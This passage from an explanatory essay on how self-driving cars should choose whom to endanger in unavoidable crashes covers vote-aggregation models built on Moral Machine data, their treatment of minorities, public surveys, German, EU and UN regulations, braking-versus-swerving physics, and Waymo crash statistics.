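To test their averaged model, Noothigattu and colleagues drew voters at random, used each voter's model to generate a noisy ranking of the options in a dilemma, and held an election among these rankings. The averaged model picked the same winner as the election in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test dilemmas when there were two options, and in 95.1 per cent when there were ten.

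The figures therefore show that averaging loses little compared with consulting the individual models. They don't measure whether those models predict what people would choose, or whether the choices are right. The three-voter example would even count as a success, because staying wins the simulated election by about 53 to 47. Noise makes A and B sometimes choose to stay, while C almost never chooses to swerve.

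The individual models are the weaker part of the system. The average voter gave 14 answers, and each model has 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would fit the same answers equally well. In a simulation with invented voters and 20 features, the system found the right winner among five options 74.6 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 88.2 per cent of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few, but they expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. They also cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution.

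Averaging votes cancels out random errors but not errors that respondents share. If most respondents have a slight bias against homeless people, adding another million respondents only makes the estimate of that bias more precise.

### How a minority fares

Averaging can also work against people with unusual views. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a population of two groups, with the minority making up a share *α*. Everyone in a group has the same weights, which can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree, from 0° for full agreement to 180° for exact opposites.

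The averaged arrow lies between the two and closer to the majority's. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

Working this out for two sizes of minority gives:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Minority of 20% wins | Minority of 40% wins |
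|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| 120° | 67% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The minority always gets its way in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, and it does worst when it disagrees most with the majority, which is when it has the most at stake.

The minority does worse if people answer tactically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches the majority's true preferences. A minority of 20 per cent can pull the average at most 14.5° away from what the majority reports, so the majority never has to exaggerate by more than that. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither would gain by changing its answers. If the groups are similar in size and have almost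 opposite preferences, no such outcome exists and each side keeps adjusting to the other.

Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer tactically, since nobody had told them that their answers might affect how a car drives. People would have more reason to do so in a public vote with real consequences. If a simple majority decided each dilemma, the minority in this model would win nothing, so averaging honest answers serves the minority better. Taking the median of each weight has the same drawback as majority rule. Picking one citizen at random and using that person's weights would give the minority exactly its share and remove any reason to lie, but Feffer and colleagues accept that this leaves a momentous decision to chance. They have more hope for discussion among the people affected than for a better formula.

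### Asking which policies are acceptable

A vote can also rule options out. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options a society should consent to, leaving the final choice among them for later. They give three reasons to reject an option: too few people approve of it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

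Their preferred way of protecting minorities lets a group block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all rank enough of the same alternatives above it. The fewer people approve of the option, the easier it is to block. Suppose 100 of 137 voters approve of a driving policy and the other 37 do not. The 37 can block it if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 63 per cent of the available policies. Under a plain majority rule, the policy would pass with 73 per cent support.

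Dong and colleagues tested several such rules on five datasets, one derived from the Moral Machine. That dataset contains 137 voters, each with 24 weights learned from the dilemmas, who judge 100 randomly generated policies in each of 60 test cases. None of the rules admitted a policy that failed the study's test of minority protection, even though some of the rules don't guarantee such protection. In all 60 cases, one rule that considers only minority protection admitted policies that fewer than half of the voters supported. Every case also contained at least one policy that all 137 voters approved of.

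This result may not show a consensus on how cars should behave, because the voters never said which policies they approved of. The researchers generated the approvals from the weights, either by assuming that each voter accepts a certain top share of the policies or by checking how often a policy agrees with the voter on sample dilemmas. With a stricter standard for approval, the unanimity might disappear.

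### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

The Moral Machine did not let participants say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that its results therefore show a preference for unequal treatment that most people do not have.

In a survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, one group had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent of the other group chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

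In a further study, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6 per cent, and for ignoring social status 84.7 per cent. Lawfulness was the only feature that a majority (53.1 per cent) wanted the car to consider, in favour of people who obey the law. Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

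Awad and colleagues replied that the wording of the new option had made it more appealing. In the first study, the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. It would have been equally accurate to describe the equal option as the car killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. The later study used less favourable wording, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also noted that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when answering. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

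Their best evidence comes from the Moral Machine website. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was the midpoint for gender, fitness, action and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or lawfulness. On the social status slider, people indicated that they wanted to treat executives and homeless people equally, although they had favoured executives in the dilemmas.

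The website set the sliders' starting positions to match each visitor's earlier answers rather than starting them at neutral. This may have drawn people towards unequal settings, although Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved.

The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both found that people want to save the greater number, and both found little explicit support for using gender, fitness or status. They disagree mainly about age. Around 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment, while most of the slider users did not. A designer who ignores gender and status would go against people's forced choices, but not against the preferences they state when given the option.

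### Does popularity make a choice right?

Even a perfect survey would only establish what people prefer. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who work on business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, have objected that a moral rule cannot be derived from such facts alone. Their objection goes back to David Hume's point that statements about what is do not imply statements about what ought to be. Most people would spare an executive before a homeless person, but concluding that a car should do the same requires a further premise, such as that cars ought to do what most people prefer. The survey does not support that premise.

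Noothigattu and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the right principles, that a car still has to do something, and that society's view may be the best approximation available. They would also like to add ethical and legal principles as these become clear, with the vote as a fallback for cases the principles leave open.

This is a reasonable defence of voting as a procedure. Democracies often settle moral disagreements by vote, and the result can bind even people who think it wrong. But a democratic vote normally follows public argument and is limited by rights that the majority cannot override. The Moral Machine had neither, and its respondents were not deciding anything. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the website's purpose as understanding how people make such decisions.

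The objection is weaker against Awad and colleagues' acceptance argument, because they claim only that a policy the public hates may fail, not that the majority is right. Their argument gives manufacturers a reason to learn what people think, and perhaps to explain themselves more carefully, but it gives no one a reason to build the public's preferences into a car.

### Who answered

More than two million people took part, but the sample was self-selected. Awad and colleagues say it does not necessarily match the population of any country and is probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who would buy self-driving cars early. They warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. But they note that the country clusters resemble ones already known from other research, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise, and that reweighting the sample to match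 national populations gave them some reassurance.

Bigman and Gray provide stronger support, although they are critics. Participants in their study who had to choose between two groups came from samples designed to resemble the American and British populations, and their choices closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. Self-selection therefore probably did not distort the main preferences much in those two countries. It is much harder to be confident about a country with barely 100 respondents.

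The sample also leans towards people who might ride in the cars. Those with no internet access still cross roads.

### The missing probabilities

In the Moral Machine, everyone in the car's path dies, and the car knows exactly who they are. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the experiment manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues list their system's lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among its limitations.

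The obvious fix is to multiply each score by the probability of its outcome. In the example with three voters, suppose staying on course would kill the adults with probability 0.9 and swerving would kill the child with probability 0.5. The expected scores are −1.26 for staying and −1.05 for swerving, so the car swerves.

Multiplication assumes that an outcome in which nobody dies scores exactly zero. It does in the formula, but no visitor ever compared a death with a safe outcome, so this zero point is untested. Krügel and Uhl's surveys also suggest that people may not want a car to multiply at all.

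Uncertainty about who the people are matters just as much. If the car assigns a probability *q* to the person on the green crossing being a child, the average weights give swerving a score of −0.9 − 1.2*q* and staying on course a score of −1.4. The car therefore swerves if *q* is below about 42 per cent and otherwise stays on course. The decision could go either way if the person is a child in a hood or a short adult.

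### Ordinary driving and language models

Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević argued in 2023 that trolley-style dilemmas are a poor way to study moral judgment in traffic, because they leave out the driver's character and the low-stakes situations that make up most journeys. They proposed showing people everyday traffic scenes in virtual reality and separately varying the driver's intention, the driver's actions and the outcome. For instance, a driver might run a red light out of impatience or to rush a sick passenger to hospital, and might or might not crash.

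Answers to such questions would be more relevant to a planner, which decides on every trip whether to edge forward or wait. They still would not translate directly into weights, because a self-driving car has no character to judge and scenes like these convey rare risks as poorly as driving clips do.

In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto published a test of four language models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The models mostly favored saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, as humans did, but often more strongly. In a 2025 follow-up, Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models. Proprietary models and the larger open ones came fairly close to the human averages, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models overemphasized particular principles.

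Matching the human averages is a strange target, however. A model that matched them perfectly would favour the executive over the homeless person, a preference the same visitors rejected when given a slider. These tests are useful for finding out what a model would choose if asked, but they do not measure how ethically it would drive.

### What a planner would need

To apply the voting rule, a planner would have to supply the features that the website simply drew on the screen.

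| Feature in the dilemmas | What the planner would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Everyone in each path, including people hidden behind others or inside vehicles |
| Child, adult or elderly | Each person's approximate age, early enough to act on it |
| Gender, fitness, pregnancy | The same, from a brief and perhaps partial view |
| Doctor, executive, homeless person, criminal | Occupation, housing and criminal record, which appearance does not reliably reveal |
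| Crossing legally or illegally | What signal the pedestrian had when stepping out |
| Certain death | The probability and severity of injury to each person on each trajectory |

The arithmetic is trivial by comparison, at 23 multiplications per outcome. A planner already estimates some of the inputs. It has to locate people and read traffic lights to drive at all, and the Munich planner calculates a probability and a severity for each possible collision. Planners do not already estimate age or status, however. Bigman and Gray note that ignoring personal features also suits the technology's current capabilities.

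A rule that used only the number of people and the legality of the crossing would be far easier to build and would keep two of the preferences that held up best in the surveys. It would also look much like existing planners. Adding up the risk to each person favours the greater number, and the Munich planner's responsibility term discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules.

The published planners show no sign of using weights from the Moral Machine or any similar vote. Apollo's obstacle cost, the Munich harm model and Censi and colleagues' rule on crash energy all leave out personal traits such as age and gender. Google's patent comes closest to a preference for social status by suggesting a higher penalty for hitting a police car or an ambulance, but that penalty depends on the vehicle rather than the person in it.

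None of this work shows what robotaxis with unpublished cost functions do. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept. The practical application they report is in food donation, where they helped 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, decide which organisations should receive incoming food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions each, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

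## What laws and official guidelines say about whom a car may endanger

Germany had official rules on choices where harm is unavoidable before Awad and colleagues published the Moral Machine's results. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) published their 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Within months the government had an action plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017).

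### The German commission on dilemmas

The commission wanted cars to drive defensively enough that dilemmas do not arise, with "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". If harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The commission had doubts even about this rule, because hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill. It adopted the rule because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

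Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

The ban on offsetting and the allowance for reducing injuries seem to conflict, and the commission's answer depends on when the decision is made. In a 2006 case about shooting down hijacked aircraft, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. A programmer, by contrast, writes the rule before anyone knows who will be in danger. If the rule lowers everyone's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination,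 which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

Suppose a car must hit and kill either one person or a group of five, and each of the six people is equally likely to be the one alone. If the car always hits the lone person, each person's chance of dying is one in six, compared with five in six if it always hits the group, so all six should prefer the first rule. But if one of them is a cyclist who always rides alone and the others always share a minibus, the cyclist dies every time under the first rule. The rule no longer lowers everyone's risk equally, so the commission's justification fails. Real traffic is somewhere between these two cases, and a rule that minimizes the number of people hit would probably shift some risk to people who travel alone.

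Even where the justification holds, the commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. They recommended further study, so "may be justifiable" reflects unresolved disagreement more than permission.

The rule protecting uninvolved people is firmer. In the earlier example of five pedestrians who step out against a red light, the rule, like RSS, would stop the car from swerving into a sixth person on the pavement. Passengers have no duty to die for others, but the car may not save them by harming a bystander. The rule does not define who is uninvolved, so it is unclear whether it covers a cyclist in the next lane, who takes part in traffic but creates very little of its danger.

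The commission also doubted that anyone could program a choice between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and a programmer cannot turn such a judgement into an instruction written years in advance.

### What the German statute requires

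In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless cars to its road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that, in translation,

1. is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
2. where harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, takes the importance of those interests into account and gives the protection of human life the highest priority;
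3. where danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The third requirement is easy to meet, because a planner that never estimates anyone's age or gender cannot weight people by either. The second resembles a ranked rule and has the same difficulty with tiny risks. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane, with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, or scrape a parked car, certainly causing $5,000 in damage but endangering no one. At the American value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, the risk to the pedestrian comes to $116, so a planner that converted everything to money would brake, while one that gave strict priority to life would scrape the parked car. The statute sets no threshold below which a risk to life stops counting.

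Much of the commission's rule 9 is missing from the statute. The section on accident avoidance does not mention offsetting victims against one another, the number of people or the protection of bystanders. It also does not rank passengers against people outside the car or say whether fault matters. A planner that minimises expected deaths and one that never swerves towards a bystander could therefore both arguably comply. The Munich planner, which gives less weight to harm to people at fault, probably could too, since crossing on red is conduct and not a personal characteristic, although a court might disagree.

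Another provision affects ordinary driving more directly. If the car could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in a safe place and switch on its hazard lights. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. A German driverless car stuck behind a double-parked van at a solid line therefore needs the supervisor's approval to cross the line. Gerdes and Thornton's car, which treats traffic law as a cost, would weigh the crossing against the delay. If a supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out, so avoiding that danger is a hard constraint.

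Manufacturers must declare to the federal motor transport authority that each vehicle meets these requirements. The vehicle's keeper must store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, including position, speed and acceleration, and injured people can demand the data to pursue a claim. The required data do not include the trajectories the planner rejected or how it scored them, so an investigator could reconstruct what the car did but might not learn how the planner weighed the alternatives.

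### European and UN rules

In 2020 a European Commission expert group published non-binding recommendations that treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash, but that the behaviour could still be acceptable if it followed from the way the car distributes risk all the time. The aim of that distribution should be safer roads and more equality between kinds of road user. The group also wanted self-driving cars to reduce the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face, for instance by adapting to them instead of requiring them to adapt.

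Binding European rules followed in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approving fully automated vehicles for set areas, set routes and automated parking. The 2022 text has the same ban on weighting by personal characteristics as the German act. It adds that the car must not put the lives of people inside above the lives of people outside, and that its avoidance strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account. A manufacturer therefore could not sell a car that protects its passengers whatever the harm to others, which was the Munich group's worry. But the text does not put people outside first, and it has no rule about the number of people at risk. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and a consolidated version is dated March 2026.

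The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific about steering. It applies to cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, it allows the car to swerve away from an imminent collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for everyone, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a driver in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. The rule would forbid the turn that Thomson's trolley driver may make, because that turn would hit the person on the other track. It would also have forbidden the first version of nuTonomy's planner from swerving into the oncoming vehicle to lower the impact speed.

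Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to two treaties on vehicle rules. They rely more on a company's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The central principle of the January draft was a general requirement that systems pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Drafters expect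 at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, so more detailed rules could follow.

China's delegate told the January session that her country was basing its national regulation on the global draft, with more detailed provisions. The American delegate planned to publish the draft for public comment.

### Why regulators prefer the careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act does not rank potential victims. A car drives legally under it if the car's risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low.

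In guidance issued in 2016, US federal regulators asked manufacturers how their cars resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and the law, and mentioned the choice between protecting a car's own occupants and those of another vehicle. The 2017 version dropped the section on ethics. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required manufacturers to certify that the cars would obey traffic law except where breaking it made occupants or other road users safer. That exception gives a planner more freedom than the German procedure does, but it does not set an order of priority between occupants and other road users.

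A standard of careful driving is practical for regulators because it applies to every trip, and they can use crash records and simulated scenarios to check whether cars meet it. They would need agreed right answers before they could test choices between lives, and Germany's commission could not produce them. A ranking of victims might also conflict with constitutional rights, as the 2006 ruling suggests, and a government that published one would have to defend it to the people it ranked lowest.

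But the standard is less definite than it sounds. Under the 2022 European text, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for its own system, taking into account, where available, accident data and the performance of carefully driven vehicles. An authority then assesses the result. The text defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the *overall* risk to occupants and other road users, compared with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. Suppose human drivers on some route injure 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians and cyclists a year, and a driverless fleet would injure 30 of each. The fleet would pass a test based on total injuries, which fall from 100 to 60, even though injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by half. Hölzer warns of this kind of shift. The sentence about vulnerability does not clearly prevent it, because that sentence is in the section on emergencies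 and uses "should" instead of "shall".

### The Moral Machine's attributes and the law

The table sets the nine attributes from the Moral Machine, strongest effect first, against the three official texts that address unavoidable harm most directly.

| Attribute | German commission, 2017 | German statute | EU regulation, 2022 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans first | Human life first | Human life first |
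| Number of people | No offsetting; general reduction of injuries may be justifiable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Age | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Legal or illegal crossing | No direct rule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Social status | Banned as a personal feature | Banned | Banned |
| Fitness | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Gender | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Passengers may not sacrifice uninvolved people | Not mentioned | People outside not subordinated |
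| Staying on course or swerving | No direct rule | Not mentioned | Braking and steering both allowed |

The public's three strongest preferences are for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The laws and guidelines accept the first, address the second cautiously or not at all, and forbid the third. A car that used Noothigattu and colleagues' averaged weights would break German law, because the weights distinguish children from adults and executives from homeless people.

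The bans cover deliberate weighting, but a car can treat people unequally without it. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that training data may underrepresent some groups. If a car detects children later than adults, it protects them less, even though nobody programmed a preference. The duty to avoid and reduce harm might cover this defect, but the ban on weighting probably does not. Fixing it may require developers to label children in their training data, so a ban on using age in the planner should not extend to recognising children.

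### Should the rules be more specific?

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who had earlier criticised the Munich planner, argue for more specific rules in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. They think the public has to decide whom cars save, because otherwise companies will. They want regulators to give more support to policies that better fit both public preferences and serious moral theories, and to use human rights to break ties.

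Paulo and Kirchmair rely on the human right to equality to rule out choosing by age, because public opinion and ethical theory are both divided. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young, but 61.1 per cent of respondents in one of Bigman and Gray's surveys preferred equal treatment. Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing by age, while utilitarians may favour the young because they have more life ahead. Paulo and Kirchmair also want cars to reduce risk, put humans before other interests, save the greater number, obey traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing. Some of these goals conflict whenever saving more people requires a swerve, and they leave much of the balancing open.

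Hölzer's review is sympathetic to the project but doubts that engineers could use the results, because current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status and sometimes miscount people. He also suspects that the book reverses a statistic. The book reports that 81.6 per cent of people in Bigman and Gray's research wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent wanted equal treatment, but he reads the supplement as giving the opposite. If he is right, an important figure in the book is wrong, but the finding may still hold, because respondents in Bigman and Gray's first survey also favoured saving the greater number.

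Hölzer proposes instead that cars brake by default, because braking in a straight line is predictable, while swerving adds uncertainty about grip, rollover and people the car has not detected. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate, and a braking rule would be convenient for a manufacturer. It is still a sensible default if it keeps the exceptions in Regulation 157, so that a car can steer into a lane it knows to be empty. But the rule leaves the danger with whoever is in front of the car, so it does not treat all potential victims equally. Hölzer replies that such dilemmas would mostly result from somebody's unlawful behaviour, which is less reassuring when that person is a child chasing a ball.

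*According to Whose Morals?* (2025) supports a public framework of principles but argues that moral preferences cannot be translated into a formal specification. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because Noothigattu and colleagues translated millions of votes into 23 weights. It is harder to get people to accept the result and to write rules that still work in cases nobody foresaw, such as the German commission's road tanker example.

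Rules about ordinary driving could be specific without ranking anyone. A regulator could set a minimum gap for passing cyclists at each speed, or limit the risk a planner may impose on any one person, as the Munich group suggests. It could also require companies to report injuries separately for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. In the example with 60 injuries, separate figures would show the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which is hidden in the total, without anyone needing to see the company's cost function.

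## How often a planner could face a choice of whom to hit

Rules about whom a car may endanger in an unavoidable crash affect its behaviour only if such crashes happen and leave the planner something to decide. Four conditions have to hold at once:

1. The car can no longer avoid a collision.
2. It can still follow at least two different trajectories.
3. Those trajectories harm different people.
4. The car can tell all this while there is still time to act.

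Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every possible movement ends in a crash. In many such states, the planner has no choice of whom to hit. A car boxed in at a red light has nowhere to go when another driver is about to run into it from behind. A car that will hit the same pedestrian whether it brakes or steers has no choice of victim either.

The first two conditions also tend to conflict, because a car with enough room to choose a path often has enough room to stop. Iagnemma (2018), an executive in the self-driving industry, argues in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* that faster reactions might give a car choices that a human driver would be too slow to make, but also help it stop or slow down first. He calls real trolley cases "vanishingly unlikely", but he defines them narrowly as cases with exactly one alternative path,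 which also ends in a fatal collision. His definition would exclude a case with three bad options, each likely to injure a different person, though the planner would still have to pick one.

### Rare, hard to detect and hard to act on

The best-known engineering argument against these dilemmas comes from the psychologist Julian De Freitas and five co-authors, including Andrea Censi, who led the work on rulebooks. *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?* summarises their argument that drivers rarely face a forced choice between two equally bad outcomes, and that such a choice would be almost impossible to recognise in time. In a shorter piece, *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) write that there is no evidence of human drivers suddenly having to choose between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. They add that a car is unlikely to detect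 personal details, let alone someone's profession, and that programming it for such scenarios would not make it safer.

Another of the co-authors, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, had written in a 2015 essay for Stanford CIS that emergency intervention systems sometimes detect objects that do not exist and miss objects that do. A car also cannot know immediately what another driver will do, how many people are in the next vehicle or how badly a crash would hurt them. If it swerves to avoid a falsely detected object, it could hit a cyclist when no one would otherwise have been hurt.

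These objections are strong against the Moral Machine's dilemmas, which depend on age and occupation. They are weaker against a choice between one pedestrian and another, because the planner only has to detect that somebody is in each path, and it already tracks people's positions. Time is also less of an obstacle for a computer than for a person. Apollo's planner took under 100 milliseconds per plan, so it could replan several times in the second before a crash. The planner does not have to identify the situation as a dilemma, because it ranks the remaining trajectories either way. If the fourth condition fails, the car still hits somebody, but the planner's choice of whom to hit is based on bad information.

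Anthony and De Freitas concede that developers may teach cars to prioritize detecting and avoiding pedestrians over stationary objects such as parked cars. They regard this as an ethical choice too, but say it matches how people learn to drive.

De Freitas and his co-authors want to test a car's common sense instead of using dilemmas. We presume that people who pass a driving test will behave sensibly in new situations. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* argues that self-driving cars do not get this presumption, and probably should not. The tests would be part of testing on the rules of the road. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* reports that the researchers want driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

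In a test of this kind, a ball might roll out between two parked cars, and the tester would check whether the test car slows down before any child appears. This is far closer to daily driving than a brake failure. The six qualities can still conflict. Braking in a straight line is the most predictable response to a child in the road, but steering into an empty lane may be safer, so the tester would have to decide how much weight to give predictability.

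### Braking distance against swerving distance

Physics limits where the first two conditions can hold together. At speed *v* and braking rate *b*, the stopping distance is again $v^2/2b$. If the car instead keeps its speed and accelerates sideways at a rate *a*, it needs $\sqrt{2y/a}$ seconds to move *y* metres to the side, and in that time it travels

$$d_{swerve} = v\sqrt{\frac{2y}{a}}$$

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed. The table assumes braking at 8 m/s² and moving 2 m sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s².

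| Speed (km/h) | Distance to stop (m) | Distance to sidestep (m) | Where the car can sidestep but not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3 | 7.5 | Nowhere |
| 50 | 12.1 | 12.4 | Nowhere |
| 70 | 23.6 | 17.4 | 17.4–23.6 m |
| 100 | 48.2 | 24.8 | 24.8–48.2 m |
| 120 | 69.4 | 29.8 | 29.8–69.4 m |

The distances a car needs to stop and to sidestep are equal at about 52 km/h. Below that speed, a car with room to sidestep also has room to stop, so it need not hit anyone. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h when someone appears 35 m ahead, it hits the person at about 52 km/h if it only brakes, but misses if it sidesteps. The planner has to choose whom to hit if a second person is standing where the sidestep would take the car.

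Even at 100 km/h, the planner faces a choice only if the first person appears between 24.8 and 48.2 m ahead, a range the car covers in 0.84 seconds. If the person appears earlier, the car can stop, and if they appear later, it can neither stop nor get clear. The second person also has to be in the way at the same time.

The 52 km/h figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Speed above which sidestepping takes less room than stopping (km/h) |
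|---|---|
| As above | 52 |
| The car must finish the 2 m sidestep pointing straight ahead | 73 |
| The car has to move only 0.5 m | 26 |
| A slippery road halves both braking and sideways grip | 36 |

The second row matters because the basic sidestep leaves the car moving sideways at 4.5 m/s, and straightening up would take another 2 m of width, which in most streets means entering the next lane. The third row describes a car that would only clip a pedestrian with its corner. Choices between victims are therefore mostly a problem on faster roads, but one could arise in town if the car would only clip someone or the street is wet.

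The calculation leaves out reaction time, which adds the same distance to both manoeuvres (6.9 m at 50 km/h for half a second) and so does not change the comparison. It also treats braking and steering as alternatives, although a car can do some of both at once. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the car uses 5 for steering, about 6.2 remains for braking. A car that swerves at 100 km/h could then slow to about 80 km/h during the swerve. Steering force takes time to build up, and a hard swerve at speed can end in a skid, so the figures make swerving look more effective than it is.

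Censi and colleagues had two vehicles appear from nowhere and limited the car's braking to 3.5 m/s² to create their dilemma at only 34 km/h.

### What robotaxi crashes look like

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious or fatal injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The published differences imply that Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,024, and that about three of the 183 were serious or fatal.

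Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers for people outside the car as well as on average. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent below the human benchmark, those that injured cyclists 86 per cent and those that injured motorcyclists 82 per cent. Together these groups account for about 13 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20 per cent of those expected of human drivers.

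The types of crash say more about possible choices than the totals do. These are the crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 241 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | 57 | 34 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 30 | 19 |
| Sideways contact | 23 | 3 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 |
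| All others | 9 | 2 |

Waymo's cars have nearly eliminated the crashes that a careful driver can prevent alone. Head-on, front-to-rear and secondary crashes make up 62 of the remaining 79, or 78 per cent, compared with under a quarter for human drivers. Somebody else probably created the danger in many of these crashes. They are also the crashes in which a car could have no good option, but the counts do not record whether it had a choice between bad ones.

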